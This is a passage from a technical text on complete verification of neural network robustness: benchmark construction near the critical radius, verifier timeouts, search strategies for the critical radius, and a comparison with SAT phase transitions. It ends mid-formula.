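SoundnessBench gives a rough idea of those failure rates. On its ReLU networks with three convolutional layers, α,β-CROWN with neuron splitting left 97.5% of the planted queries and 82.5% of the regular ones unresolved. If a query is equally likely to be of either kind, a timeout raises the probability that it has a planted counterexample only from 50% to 54%. A timeout on a planted query always means that the verifier failed to find an existing counterexample. Troxell and colleagues built instances that are robust by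 construction, so a timeout on one of those always means that the verifier failed to prove robustness.

The verifier's progress before a timeout can also be misleading. At radius 0.915 in the tilted example, 1,023 of the 1,024 leaves close, and the last one contains the counterexample. Ren and colleagues describe a proof as finding, on every path through the tree, the depth at which the bound stops being negative. A path that leads to a counterexample has no such depth, no matter how many other paths have closed.

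We cannot tell from competition results how common hidden counterexamples are, because a violated query stays unresolved until someone finds its counterexample. In the CIFAR-100 set, α,β-CROWN proved 127 queries, found 33 counterexamples and left 40 queries open. SuperSimple's attack also found 33, so every counterexample that α,β-CROWN found may have been easy to find. Some of the 40 open queries may have counterexamples that are harder to find.

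Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools settled every query on the much smaller ACAS Xu networks, so the known counterexamples include those that a simple attack misses. SuperSimple, one such attack, found 38 of the 47 counterexamples. Better tools found the other nine quickly, so these were hard to find only for a weak attack.

For these reasons, timeouts should be reported separately when describing a network's robustness. On one CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 2/255, Zhang and colleagues had robustness proofs for 900 of the 10,000 test images, while 1,207 were unresolved. The network therefore classifies between 9% and 21% of the images correctly and robustly. BaB-Attack found counterexamples for 26 of the unresolved images, which lowered the upper bound to 20.8%.

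A timeout is more informative if the verifier also reports its bounds. The relaxation gives a lower bound on the slack, and the smallest margin the attack found gives an upper bound. At radius 0.93 in the tilted example, the interval bound before any splits is −0.953. An attack that ends at a corner with five positive inputs finds a margin of 0.0235. The true slack, −0.023, lies between these bounds, but so does zero, so they do not settle the query. A proof at a larger radius or a counterexample at a smaller one would settle it.

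## Test instances placed near the critical radius

A query that every verifier answers in a second, or that none can resolve, does not show which verifier is better. Designers of test sets therefore look for queries that a quick attack and a fast relaxation both fail to settle, but that a good branch-and-bound search might. For robustness queries, this means choosing radii near ε*. Such test sets separate tools well, but the running times measured on them are for queries chosen because they were slow.

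### Choosing a radius for each image

The most deliberate example is oval21, a set of 30 queries from the 2021 competition. Its designers, the OVAL team, gave each image its own radius. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) report their reasoning in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, which was that a single radius for all images makes some queries easy for every tool and others too hard for any tool to solve.

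They took three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks with 3,172 to 6,756 ReLUs and drew ten correctly classified images for each. Two binary searches then located each image's unresolved interval. One found the largest radius at which a gradient attack failed, and the other found the smallest radius at which a relaxation failed to prove robustness. The test radius lies two-thirds of the way up the interval:

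ε = ⅓ × (lower end) + ⅔ × (upper end).

In the two-neuron example, the ends are 5/3 and 3, so the formula gives a radius of 2.56, about 85% of ε*. The network is robust at that radius, but the verifier needs a split to prove it.

The formula can also produce a violated query. In the tilted ten-input network, ε* is 0.909, but a gradient attack can fail at any radius below 1. If the relaxation failed at every radius from 0.8 up, the test radius would be 0.933, slightly above ε*.

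Troxell and colleagues later ran five verifiers on oval21 with a 360-second limit, half the original. Marabou solved 20 of the 30 queries, NeuralSAT 18, α,β-CROWN 15, PyRAT 8 and nnenum 3.

### Removing the easy queries

Other designers keep a single radius and remove the easy queries. For a 2021 set on residual networks, a type of image classifier, the α,β-CROWN team first measured how many test images two fast methods could settle: a gradient attack with five restarts, and CROWN, a relaxation without splitting. The percentages below are shares of the correctly classified images, calculated from the accuracies that Bak and colleagues report.

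| Network and radius | Attack succeeds | CROWN proves robustness | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-2B, 1/255 | 10% | 83% | 7% |
| ResNet-2B, 2/255 | 21% | 39% | 40% |
| ResNet-4B, 1/255 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| ResNet-4B, 2/255 | 20% | 0.3% | 79% |

The team chose a radius of 2/255 for the smaller network and 1/255 for the larger one to make the problems suitably difficult. It then drew 72 images from those that survived the attack. CROWN alone could still verify about half of the surviving images for the smaller network and a third for the larger one.

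Some later sets also exclude easy proofs. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 set for vision transformers leaves out images that either an attack with 1,000 restarts or a CROWN-like bound can settle, so almost every remaining query is in the unresolved interval. The CIFAR-100 set leaves out images that CROWN can prove robust but keeps a small share (about 18%) with known counterexamples to help catch tools that wrongly report robustness. The transformer set has few such checks. Zhou and colleagues addressed this weakness in SoundnessBench by planting counterexamples.

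Filtering raises the average running time even though no individual query gets slower. If the two filtering methods take almost no time, keeping only the images that neither settles would multiply the mean time on ResNet-2B by about 2.5 at 2/255. The factor would be about 14 at 1/255, where only 7% of the images are unresolved.

The 2026 set Challenging Certified Training shows the effect of selection directly, because its designer, Konstantin Kaulen, first ran the full population of 60,000 queries, 10,000 for each of six networks trained for robustness. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN timed out on only 2,994 queries, or 5%. The share ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks.

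For each network, Kaulen then picked two queries that had taken less than 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100, three that had taken 100 to 1,000, and three that had timed out. Timeouts make up 30% of this selection, compared with 5% of the full population. The selected queries averaged at least 332 seconds in the original run, whereas timeouts contributed only 50 seconds to the mean over all 60,000 queries. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 selected queries (63%), although it had settled 95% of the full population. The rate was lower partly because the competition had a shorter time limit, averaging 360 seconds per query.

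The baseline tool SuperSimple settled 147 of 180 image queries in a set from the CORA team, while the best tools settled 152. The set's description mentions no such filter. On the filtered CIFAR-100 set, SuperSimple proved no queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. The filter is probably not the only reason for the larger gap, because the networks also differ and SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

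A filtered set is also a poor test of whether solving time falls farther from the critical radius ε*, because the designer may have removed the queries that are quick to solve on both sides.

### Points for easy and hard answers

Competition scoring of easy violated queries has changed. In 2021, a tool earned 10 points for a proof or for a counterexample that random tests and simple attacks had missed, but only 1 point for a counterexample that a simple attack could find. It lost 100 points for a wrong answer, and the two fastest tools on each query received a small bonus. DNNF, which only searches for counterexamples, scored 24.3 overall, against 779.7 for the winner.

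By 2025, the scoring no longer made this distinction. The rules in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* awarded 10 points for every correct answer, deducted 150 points for a wrong one, and gave no bonus for speed. The 2026 competition kept these rules.

The change matters most for tools that are good at finding counterexamples but weak at proving robustness. SuperSimple's 33 counterexamples on the CIFAR-100 set earned it 330 points in 2026, about 21% of the winner's total. Under the 2021 weights, without speed bonuses, they would have earned it 33 points, or 2.5% of the winner's total.

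Time limits also affect the evidence. The designer of each set chooses the limits, but the rules cap the total for a set at six hours. A set of 100 queries therefore allows an average of at most 3.6 minutes per query, and proofs that take longer than the limit time out.

### Networks with a known critical radius

The two searches used to build oval21 only bracket ε*. Troxell and colleagues instead generate queries whose answers they know in advance. Their framework, VeriStress-GT, has nine ways of constructing a robust query, and one of them calculates the critical radius exactly.

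This construction uses mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each rival class, a solver finds the smallest radius at which some input gives that class a score at least as high as the correct one. A ReLU with input z between l and u and output y needs one extra variable a, which is either 0 or 1. A standard encoding is

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u × a, y ≤ z − l × (1 − a).

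Setting a to 1 forces y = z, and setting it to 0 forces y = 0, so the constraints describe the neuron exactly. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints would reduce to the triangle relaxation. The critical radius ε* is the smallest radius over all rival classes. Troxell and colleagues then set the test radius to a fraction of ε*, from 0.5 to 0.9999.

Finding ε* this way means solving the hard problem completely, which in practice limits the size of the network. The test networks had 50 inputs, five classes and two hidden layers of 5 to 100 neurons each. Five verifiers had 600 seconds per query on a server with 32 processor cores, and gave these results on the 31 exact-radius queries:

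| Verifier | Solved | Mean time, counting a timeout as 600 s |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 27 | 127 s |
| nnenum | 24 | 136 s |
| α,β-CROWN | 19 | 242 s |
| Marabou | 19 | 229 s |
| PyRAT | 19 | 99 s |

The means do not show the sharp division between quick proofs and failures. If all 12 of α,β-CROWN's failures ran to the limit, its 19 successes took about 17 seconds on average. PyRAT has the lowest mean because at most three of its 12 failures were timeouts. Any more would have made its mean higher. The others must have ended differently, such as with an error or an "unknown" verdict, which the mean leaves out.

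The ranking also differs from the competition's, where α,β-CROWN came first. These networks are much smaller than the competition's, and the experiment did not use the graphics processors that α,β-CROWN was designed for.

Closeness to the boundary seems to make queries harder to verify across the suite. Two of the nine constructions, the exact-radius one and one based on polynomials, place queries near a known boundary. α,β-CROWN failed on 18 of the 53 queries from these two (34%) and on 14 of the 172 queries from the others (8%). The constructions also differ in architecture and size, so closeness may not explain the entire difference. Because all 225 queries are robust, the suite tests whether verifiers can prove robustness and provides no evidence about running times above ε*.

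### A buffer from a curved boundary

The polynomial construction uses networks whose neurons raise their input to a power instead of applying a ReLU. The margin is then a polynomial in the inputs, and the decision boundary is the surface where it equals zero. Troxell and colleagues build each query in four steps:

1. Draw a random line through the input space. Along this line, the margin is a polynomial in one variable, and each of its roots gives a point p on the boundary.
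2. Move every input by 0.02 away from p, in the direction that raises the margin. The result is the reference input x0.
3. Set the radius to 0.02 − δ, so that p lies outside the box by a buffer of δ.
4. Search the box for any other part of the boundary, and discard the query if the search finds one.

The point p shows that ε* is at most 0.02. If a query is robust, its ratio ε/ε* therefore lies between ε/0.02 and 1.

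Step 4 is a weak point because its search runs a local optimiser from 50 random starting points and, like any attack, can miss adversarial examples. The "robust" labels on these 22 queries are therefore less certain than labels from an exact calculation.

Two verifiers gave the following results on networks of degree 10, with a time limit of 360 seconds. The first row covers three queries, and each other row covers one.

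| Buffer δ | ε/0.02 | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.75 | 8–10 s | 38–44 s |
| 0.002 | 0.90 | 35 s | timeout |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 32 s | timeout |
| 0.0005 | 0.975 | 34 s | timeout |
| 0.0002 | 0.99 | 35 s | timeout |
| 0.0001 | 0.995 | timeout | timeout |

This comes close to the missing plot of running time against ε/ε*, at least for the robust side. α,β-CROWN's running time rises once, then stays level while the buffer shrinks tenfold, until the verifier fails. But the rows are separate queries rather than a sweep around one input, and the radius grows by a third from the first row to the last.

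Another experiment used five queries per setting and a 300-second time limit. α,β-CROWN proved all five with a buffer of 0.005, four with 0.001 and one with 0.0001. The successful proofs took 7 to 8 seconds on average at all three buffers, so shrinking the buffer mostly turned quick proofs into timeouts.

Raising the degree with the buffer fixed at 0.005 had a similar effect. The verifier proved all five queries at every degree tested up to 16, but only four at degree 18, three at 20 and two at 22. Changing the number of inputs or hidden neurons made little difference. However, a fixed buffer does not guarantee a fixed slack. The buffer is a distance and the slack is a difference in scores, and a higher degree can change how quickly the margin rises away from the boundary.

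### When rounding decides the verdict

Very close to ε*, the slack can be smaller than a program's numerical error. Suppose ε* is 0.01 and the slack shrinks by 5 for each unit of radius. At 0.999 of ε*, the slack is 0.00005, half the output tolerance the 2026 competition allows.

When Troxell and colleagues set the radius to 0.999 of the exact critical radius, several verifiers reported counterexamples to robust queries. Over the whole suite, Marabou gave five false SAT verdicts, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one, while α,β-CROWN and PyRAT gave none. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. The calculated critical radius, ε*, also has limited precision. For a query at 0.9999 of that radius, overestimating ε* by slightly more than one part in ten thousand would make the "robust" label wrong.

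Competition organisers faced the same problem. In earlier years, they accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the specification's constraints. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance on the input changes the query by enlarging the input region. A query just below ε* can then have a counterexample in the enlarged region but none in the original, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be counted as correct.

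This is why the 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input. The organisers also check every counterexample with one fixed version of the software that runs the network, which makes borderline verdicts reproducible.

Troxell and colleagues also tested radii slightly above ε* and found an error unrelated to rounding. One popular verifier, which they do not name, could report a violated query as robust. A counterexample exists if any rival class can outscore the correct one, so a solver that checks the rivals one by one should return SAT as soon as it finds one that can. This verifier appeared to return the result for the last rival it checked, even if an earlier check had found a counterexample. The developers have since fixed the bug.

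Queries just above ε* are well suited to exposing this kind of error because usually only one rival can overtake the correct class there. With five classes, there are four rivals, and if each is equally likely to be the nearest, the last one checked will be the wrong one three times out of four. At much larger radii, several rivals can usually overtake the correct class, so the last one checked is more likely to be among them, which hides the bug.

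### Five measures of difficulty

To describe why a query is hard, Troxell and colleagues estimate five quantities, which they call its Difficulty Profile. All five can be calculated without running a complete verifier:

- The minimum margin is the smallest margin among sampled inputs, an estimate of the slack.
- The relative gap is the minimum margin minus the interval bound, divided by the size of the minimum margin.
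- The unstable fraction is the share of neurons that interval arithmetic cannot fix as on or off.
- The local-region complexity is the logarithm of the number of clearly different gradients in the sample.
- The effective gradient dimension measures how many inputs the margin depends on at once.

In the two-neuron example, only some of these change much as the radius approaches ε*. The values below assume a dense, even sample.

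| Measure | Radius 2 | Radius 2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum margin | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Relative gap | 6 | 78 |
| Unstable fraction | 1 | 1 |
| Local-region complexity | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Effective gradient dimension | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The first two measures overlap because the relative gap has the minimum margin in its denominator. The smaller margin accounts for a factor of ten in the relative gap's thirteenfold rise here, and looser bounds account for a factor of only 1.3.

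In a set of 90 MNIST queries, the last 16 had relative gaps above 200,000, far larger than the rest. Troxell and colleagues conclude that loose interval bounds were probably the main obstacle. But a bound that is 200 too low also gives a relative gap of 200,000 when the minimum margin is 0.001, so small margins could partly explain the large gaps.

Their other diagnoses give clearer evidence of causes besides slack. The seven hard image queries with effective dimensions above 1,000 all came from oval21. The OVAL team had placed every query in that set in its unresolved interval, so the position of the radius alone does not explain why these seven stood out. Across all the test sets, the unstable fraction had little effect on the timeout rate when the effective dimension was small.

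Troxell and colleagues also tried and rejected about twenty other measures. They dropped the average margin because one low-margin area can make a query hard even when the average is large. They dropped parameter count because it does not distinguish an easy large network from a hard small one. They do not claim that the five they kept are enough to predict running time.

### Slow queries far from any counterexample

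One construction in VeriStress-GT produces difficult queries that have no critical radius. It arranges neurons in pairs whose inputs are γ + s and γ − s, where γ is a positive constant and s is a weighted sum of the changes to the input. At least one neuron in each pair stays on, so the larger of the two outputs is always γ + |s|. The margin is the smallest of these values over all the pairs. It is lowest at or near the reference input and never falls below the smallest γ, so no input is a counterexample.

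A relaxation that treats the neurons separately can still turn off both neurons in a pair, which gives a bound of zero. The slack stays the same as the box grows, but more neurons become unstable and the relaxation gets looser. PyRAT proved all 14 such queries, α,β-CROWN proved 13, NeuralSAT six and Marabou two. The values of γ ranged from 0.00001 to 100, so some of these queries have almost no slack even though they hold at every radius.

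In *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, Li and Nguyen present ReluSplitter, a tool that makes existing queries harder. It finds neurons that are stable over the region and rewrites the network so that some of the computation passes through unstable ones. The new network gives the same output for every input and needs no retraining.

The two-neuron example allows a similar rewrite by hand. At radius 0.5, the neuron ReLU(x + 1) is always on. Its input can also be written as

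x + 1 = 1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which is true for every x but adds two unstable neurons. The triangle relaxation no longer recognises that their difference is exactly x. Its lower bound on the margin drops from 1.0 to 0.875, while the true slack remains 1.0. The relaxation gap has therefore grown from zero to 0.125 without any change in the function.

On a large network, many small losses of this kind can push the bound below zero and force the verifier to split. The rewritten queries in the 2026 ReluSplitter set therefore have three times the time limit of the originals. That set has 120 queries, based on older ones from ACAS Xu, MNIST, oval21 and another CIFAR-10 set.

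A rewritten query has the same slack, critical radius and counterexamples as the original because the function is the same. Any extra running time must come from how the network represents the function and how the verifier handles that representation. Comparing the two versions isolates this effect, just as moving the threshold over a fixed region isolates the effect of slack.

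## Computing the critical radius from queries of unequal cost

The choice of test radius can decide which of two networks looks more robust. On MNIST training images, Bosman and colleagues found that a network called net was robust on all of its correctly classified images at radius 0.012, compared with 93% for a larger network, relu_4_1024. At radius 0.04 the order reversed, with net at 49% and the larger network at 66%. Computing each image's critical radius ε* avoids this problem because it gives the share of robust images at every radius. But this takes several queries per image, and the queries that locate ε* most precisely are the slowest.

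### One binary search

The verdict changes only once as the radius grows, so binary search with any complete verifier can find where it changes. The search keeps a lower radius at which the network is robust and an upper radius at which it is not. Each step queries the midpoint and replaces one of the two radii according to the result.

Suppose the grid has a step of 0.001, the first bracket runs from 0 to 0.064, and the unknown critical radius ε* is 0.0433. Assume a proof at a radius d grid steps from ε* takes 1,000/d² seconds. An attack finds a counterexample in one second at any radius of 0.045 or more, but it fails at 0.044, where branch and bound takes 400 seconds.

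| Query | Radius | Answer | Assumed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | robust | 8 s |
| 2 | 0.048 | violated | 1 s |
| 3 | 0.040 | robust | 92 s |
| 4 | 0.044 | violated | 400 s |
| 5 | 0.042 | robust | 592 s |
| 6 | 0.043 | robust | 11,111 s |

The last query accounts for 91% of the total time. With a limit of one hour per query, it times out after taking up more than three-quarters of the search's 4,693 seconds, and the search ends with a bracket from 0.042 to 0.044.

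Halving the grid step adds one more query, typically about half as far from ε* as the previous one. Under the assumed rule, that query takes about four times as long as the previous one. On a real network, the finite number of unstable neurons eventually stops this growth, but queries usually reach the time limit first.

A counterexample can narrow the bracket further without another query. The search used by Elsaleh and colleagues lowers the upper end to the counterexample's distance from the reference input, which may be smaller than the query's radius. This doesn't help if the attack has pushed any input coordinate to the limit of its allowed range, as gradient attacks often do, because the distance then equals the radius.

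### Several radii at once

Bosman and colleagues reduce the waiting time by running k queries in parallel, at radii that divide the bracket into k + 1 equal parts. They cancel any query that an earlier answer makes redundant. When a query finishes without making the others redundant, its processor starts on the midpoint of the new bracket.

In the example, two parallel queries would start at 0.021 and 0.043. The proof at 0.021 takes two seconds. While the query at 0.043 continues, the free processor resolves 0.042, 0.053, 0.047 and 0.044 in turn, finishing after 996 seconds. The query at 0.043 runs until its one-hour limit. The bracket is the same as before, but the search takes 3,600 seconds instead of 4,693. Running queries in parallel lets the shorter ones finish during the longest, but the search still takes at least as long as the longest query it needs.

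Bosman and colleagues tested this on 12 conventionally trained MNIST networks, using up to 100 training images for each. The grid had 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399, and each query ran on one processor core with a one-hour limit. The averages below are per image.

| Parallel queries | Queries started | Wall-clock time | Processor time | Queries cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 9,781 s | 10,162 s | 1% |
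| 2 | 11.8 | 6,717 s | 12,750 s | 15% |
| 4 | 18.3 | 5,574 s | 19,582 s | 31% |
| 8 | 28.5 | 4,433 s | 27,234 s | 49% |
| 16 | 22.5 | 5,878 s | 15,657 s | 48% |

Running two queries in parallel cut the wait by 31% but used 25% more processor time than running them one at a time. Running eight cut the wait by 55% but used 2.7 times as much processor time. With 16, the wait grew again, which Bosman and colleagues link to the smaller share of memory available to each query. All five settings gave the same lower bounds on ε*.

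Across the five settings, 3,432 of the 107,495 queries timed out and 6,205 ran out of memory. Of the memory failures, 5,643 occurred in the runs with one query at a time, even though each query had the most memory available in those runs. These failures affected 39% of the queries there, so the comparison between running one query at a time and running two may partly reflect memory problems rather than parallelism.

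Missing answers also explain why the searches needed more queries than theory predicts. With 200 radii, plain binary search should need at most eight queries, but the average was 12.7. For two parallel queries, the theory behind the parallel version, by Cicalese and colleagues, gives a maximum of 11 if at most one answer is missing, but the measured average was 11.8.

### The verification gap

When queries near ε* go unresolved, the search ends with a bracket wider than one grid step. Bosman and colleagues call its width the verification gap, which is the smallest radius with a known counterexample minus the largest radius with a proof. They use the largest proved radius as a conservative estimate of ε*, although the true value could lie anywhere in the bracket.

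For the 12 conventionally trained networks, the gap was almost always a single grid step. With two parallel queries, only 61 of 2,301 training and test images had a failed query inside the final bracket.

The gap was often much wider for other networks. The next table gives the average gap on test images after standard training and after adversarial training with single-step (FGSM) or multi-step (PGD) gradient attacks. GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs. The grid step is 0.002 for MNIST and 1/255 (about 0.004) for the other datasets.

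| Network | Standard | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nn | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| MNIST, relu_4_1024 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| GTSRB, 6_256 | 0.005 | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| GTSRB, 7_1024 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 0.016 | 0.029 | 0.048 |
| CIFAR-10, 7_1024 | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.023 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.046 |

A given gap matters more when the critical radii are small. For relu_4_1024 with PGD training, the average proved radius was 0.290, so a gap of 0.003 is about 1% of it. For the GTSRB network 7_1024 with the same training, the average proved radius was 0.015 and the gap was 0.029. The bracket's upper end was about three times its lower end, which is too imprecise for most comparisons between networks.

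Bosman and colleagues think the failures on the fully connected GTSRB and CIFAR-10 networks occurred because queries close to the boundary between safe and unsafe radii are difficult. The fully connected GTSRB figures fit this explanation best. On 7_1024, 291 queries timed out with standard training, 900 with FGSM and 1,169 with PGD, and there were no other errors. On the CIFAR-10 network of the same shape, 93 queries timed out with standard training, but 4,223 ended in errors. The convolutional GTSRB network had errors and no timeouts. Crashes and memory failures also leave queries unresolved, but they are weak evidence that proofs near ε* take longer.

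The CIFAR-10 averages also leave out many images. For 7_1024 with PGD training, 62% of the test images have no gap to average because no query succeeded on them at any radius.

The search can take a long time even when the gap is small. Adversarial training raised the number of timeouts on the MNIST network nn from 3 to 209 with FGSM and 178 with PGD, while the gap grew by only 0.001. Each timeout takes an hour, but it widens the bracket by only one step if the verifier settles the queries at both neighbouring radii.

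### Stopping before the peak

Whatever the search strategy, a verifier has to prove robustness at 0.042 or above to show that ε* is at least 0.042. A search can avoid the slowest queries only by accepting a wider bracket around ε*, so the practical question is when to give up on a query.

Streeter and Smith (2007), in *Using Decision Procedures Efficiently for Optimization*, study the general version of this problem. Many optimisation methods repeatedly query a solver to determine whether a solution exists with an objective value below a given threshold, and the solver's running time varies widely with the threshold. For the critical radius, a solution is a misclassified input, and its objective value is its distance from the reference input. They present a query strategy with theoretical guarantees and apply it to planning and job-shop scheduling. Streeter's thesis, *Using online algorithms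 to solve NP-hard problems more efficiently in practice*, describes an adaptive strategy that also limits how long to wait for each answer.

A simple strategy of this kind starts with a short time limit, searches the grid, treats timeouts as unknown, and doubles the limit only when no other query can narrow the bracket. With a limit of 100 seconds, the example search proves robustness at 0.040, times out at 0.044, 0.042 and 0.041, and finds counterexamples at 0.046 and 0.045. After about 400 seconds, the bracket is 0.040–0.045. The search with a one-hour limit took almost twelve times as long but narrowed the bracket to 0.042–0.044.

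This strategy has a worst-case guarantee if the running time rises steadily up to ε* and falls steadily beyond it:

1. For any limit T, the radii that time out form one unbroken stretch around ε*. On a grid of n radii, finding both ends takes at most about 2 log₂ n queries.
2. The limits used so far add up to less than 2T, so the total time is below about 4T log₂ n.
3. If the search did not finish at the previous limit, T/2, at least one of the two queries on either side of ε* takes longer than T/2. Any search needs both answers to close the bracket.

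The total time is therefore at most about 8 log₂ n times the least possible. For 200 radii that is a factor of 61, but most searches will take much less time than this because verdicts carry over from one time limit to the next and many queries finish early. If running times are uneven, the radii that time out may not form a single interval, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Elsaleh and colleagues continue a single search after timeouts by moving the queries away from the middle of the bracket. If the query at the midpoint times out, they try a quarter of the way up from the lower end. If that also times out, they try a quarter of the way down from the upper end. Further timeouts move the queries closer to the ends, where they should be easier, and after any verdict the search returns to the midpoint. In the example, a timeout at 0.043 would lead to a query at 0.0425. Under the assumed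 rule, that proof would take about 26 minutes, so it would finish within the hour and narrow the bracket.

A search could also stop a query as soon as a timeout looks likely. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, trained classifiers to predict, at checkpoints every ten seconds, whether a query would still be unsolved at its 600-second limit. They trained a separate classifier for each combination of checkpoint, verifier and benchmark. Each is a random forest that combines the votes of 200 decision trees.

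Some of its inputs describe the query at the start:

- the margin at the reference input
- the smallest margin that the attack found
- the bounds from the relaxation before any splits
- the number of unstable neurons

Other measures track the progress of the search. They include the number of cases, the share of cases already closed, the depth of the tree and the current lowest bound. For α,β-CROWN, the number of cases and the lowest bound had the most influence overall. The number of unstable neurons had little influence, probably because no run came close to exploring the full tree.

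Kaulen and colleagues simulated early stopping on recorded runs of three verifiers. When they required 99% confidence before stopping a query, total running time fell by 64% on average. The totals for α,β-CROWN over all 11 benchmarks show how much each level of confidence saves:

| Confidence required | GPU hours | Solved queries lost |
|---|---|---|
| no early stopping | 325.8 | 0 of 5,785 |
| 99% | 71.4 | 17 |
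| 90% | 48.9 | 41 |
| 50% | 35.1 | 160 |

On oval21, whose queries all come from unresolved intervals, the 99% setting used 15% of the original time and lost 3 of 210 solved queries. The largest loss was on a small convolutional MNIST network, where α,β-CROWN solved 10 fewer queries and still used 80% of the original time. Very few queries on that network had timed out, so the classifier had few examples of timeouts to learn from.

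These savings leave out the time needed to produce the training data. Each classifier was trained on four-fifths of a benchmark's queries, all run to completion or to the time limit. A study of many images on one network could take its training data from its first searches and so spread that time over the whole study. The simulation also treated every query separately, so it does not show how early stopping affects a search for ε*. In the example search, stopping the query at 0.043 after a minute would cut the total time from 4,693 to 1,153 seconds without changing the bracket. Wrongly stopping the query at 0.042 as well would leave 0.040 or 0.041 as the largest proved radius.

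### One optimisation run

A solver can directly minimise the distance to a misclassified input instead of testing one radius at a time. Bosman and colleagues describe two tools that do this. MIPVerify, by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, uses mixed-integer programming, and MarabouOpt, by Strong and colleagues, adapts Marabou. MarabouOpt solves more instances than MIPVerify on some benchmarks, and the two complement each other.

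The optimiser splits cases as a verifier does, but for each case it calculates a lower bound on the distance to any counterexample in that case. The smallest of these bounds is a lower bound on ε*, and the distance to the closest counterexample found so far is an upper bound, so a run that stops early still returns an interval containing ε*.

The original ten-input example, whose critical radius is 1, shows what this saves. With interval arithmetic, fixing k signs rules out every counterexample closer than 10/(20 − k). The lower bound on ε* rises as the tree grows:

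| Signs fixed | Leaves | Proved lower bound on ε* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.625 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.833 |
| 9 | 512 | 0.909 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 |

A binary search between 0.5 and 1 would start a new tree for every query. Its proofs at 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375 have 128, 512 and 1,024 leaves, and each further halving of the bracket adds another tree of 1,024 leaves. The optimiser gets the exact answer and builds the largest tree only once. It cannot skip that tree, because it must prove that no counterexample lies closer than the best one it has found.

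Using a mixed-integer encoding to minimize the distance to a counterexample has a disadvantage on networks with many unstable neurons, because the encoding needs a range for each neuron that holds at every distance under consideration. If the starting region is much larger than ε*, the ranges are wide and the relaxation is loose. Finding a close counterexample first helps, since the solver can then exclude everything further away.

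Bosman and colleagues chose to search over separate queries because that works with any verifier. A new verifier, or one that supports a different type of layer, can replace the old one even if it has no special optimisation mode.

### Reusing conflicts from larger radii

A verifier repeats less work across queries if it stores what it has already ruled out. Elsaleh and colleagues record conflicts, which are combinations of on-off neuron states for which the current region contains no counterexample. If a query at radius 0.048 shows that no counterexample has neuron 3 on and neuron 7 off, the same holds at 0.042, because the smaller box lies inside the larger one.

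Reusing a conflict from a smaller radius at a larger one would be unsound, as the two-neuron example, whose critical radius is 3, shows. At radius 2.9, the verifier can rule out every counterexample with ReLU(x) on. At radius 3.2, the input x = 3.2 is misclassified with that neuron on, so reusing the conflict there would lead to a false proof. The conflict that the neuron cannot be off holds at both 3.2 and 2.9, so reusing it at 2.9 is sound and leaves only one case to check.

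Conflicts carry over only from larger radii to smaller ones, which limits how much a binary search can reuse. After a proof, every later query has a larger radius, so the conflicts from that proof are never useful again. Conflicts from violated queries and timeouts can be reused, but a violated query that an attack settles immediately produces none. Most of the reusable work therefore comes from slow queries near or above ε*.

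Elsaleh and colleagues added this method to Marabou. At each case in the tree, a solver for logical formulas compares the neuron states fixed so far with the inherited conflicts. It either closes the case or works out further states that must follow. On 1,000 MNIST test images and a precision of 0.001, the results were:

| | Without reuse | With reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Critical radii found within the time limit | 160 | 185 |
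| Mean solving time | 315.6 s | 233.5 s |

Mean time fell by 26%. Each search recorded an average of 107 conflicts, but inherited conflicts closed a case or fixed further neuron states only about eight times. One reason may be that the recorded conflicts include unnecessary neuron states. A conflict with ten states applies only to cases that match all ten, even if two were enough to rule out a counterexample.

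Reuse makes queries near the peak faster, but the search still has to run them, and 815 of the 1,000 searches ran out of time. The choice of verifier, precision and time limit can matter more than reuse. Bosman and colleagues used a different verifier and a grid step of 0.002 on a network with the same name, and bounded the critical radius of every image they tried in an average of about 15 minutes each.

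Conflict reuse helped more when each new query's input region lay inside an earlier one's. For a spacecraft-docking controller, Elsaleh and colleagues split the input region whenever a query timed out and reused the conflicts from the whole region in each part. Over 491 queries, the mean time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds.

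## How far the comparison with satisfiability phase transitions holds

Running times for satisfiability problems also rise and then fall as a single parameter increases. Since the early 1990s, researchers have found that randomly generated instances are hardest around the point where most of them stop having solutions. They call this point a phase transition, after abrupt physical changes such as freezing. The comparison helps to explain why queries near ε* are slow, but optimisation problems with a bound, such as deciding whether a delivery route can be shorter than 100 kilometres, are a closer match.

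### Random 3-SAT

A satisfiability problem has true-or-false variables and clauses that restrict them. In 3-SAT, every clause involves three variables, as in "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". This clause rules out one of the eight combinations of values for x₁, x₂ and x₃. A formula is a set of clauses, and it is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes every clause true.

To generate a random formula, draw three different variables for each clause and flip a coin for each one to decide whether the clause asks for true or false. The main parameter is the ratio of clauses to variables. With few clauses, many assignments remain. Each new clause rules out an eighth of all assignments, so a formula with 300 variables and m clauses has on average

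2³⁰⁰ × (7/8)^m

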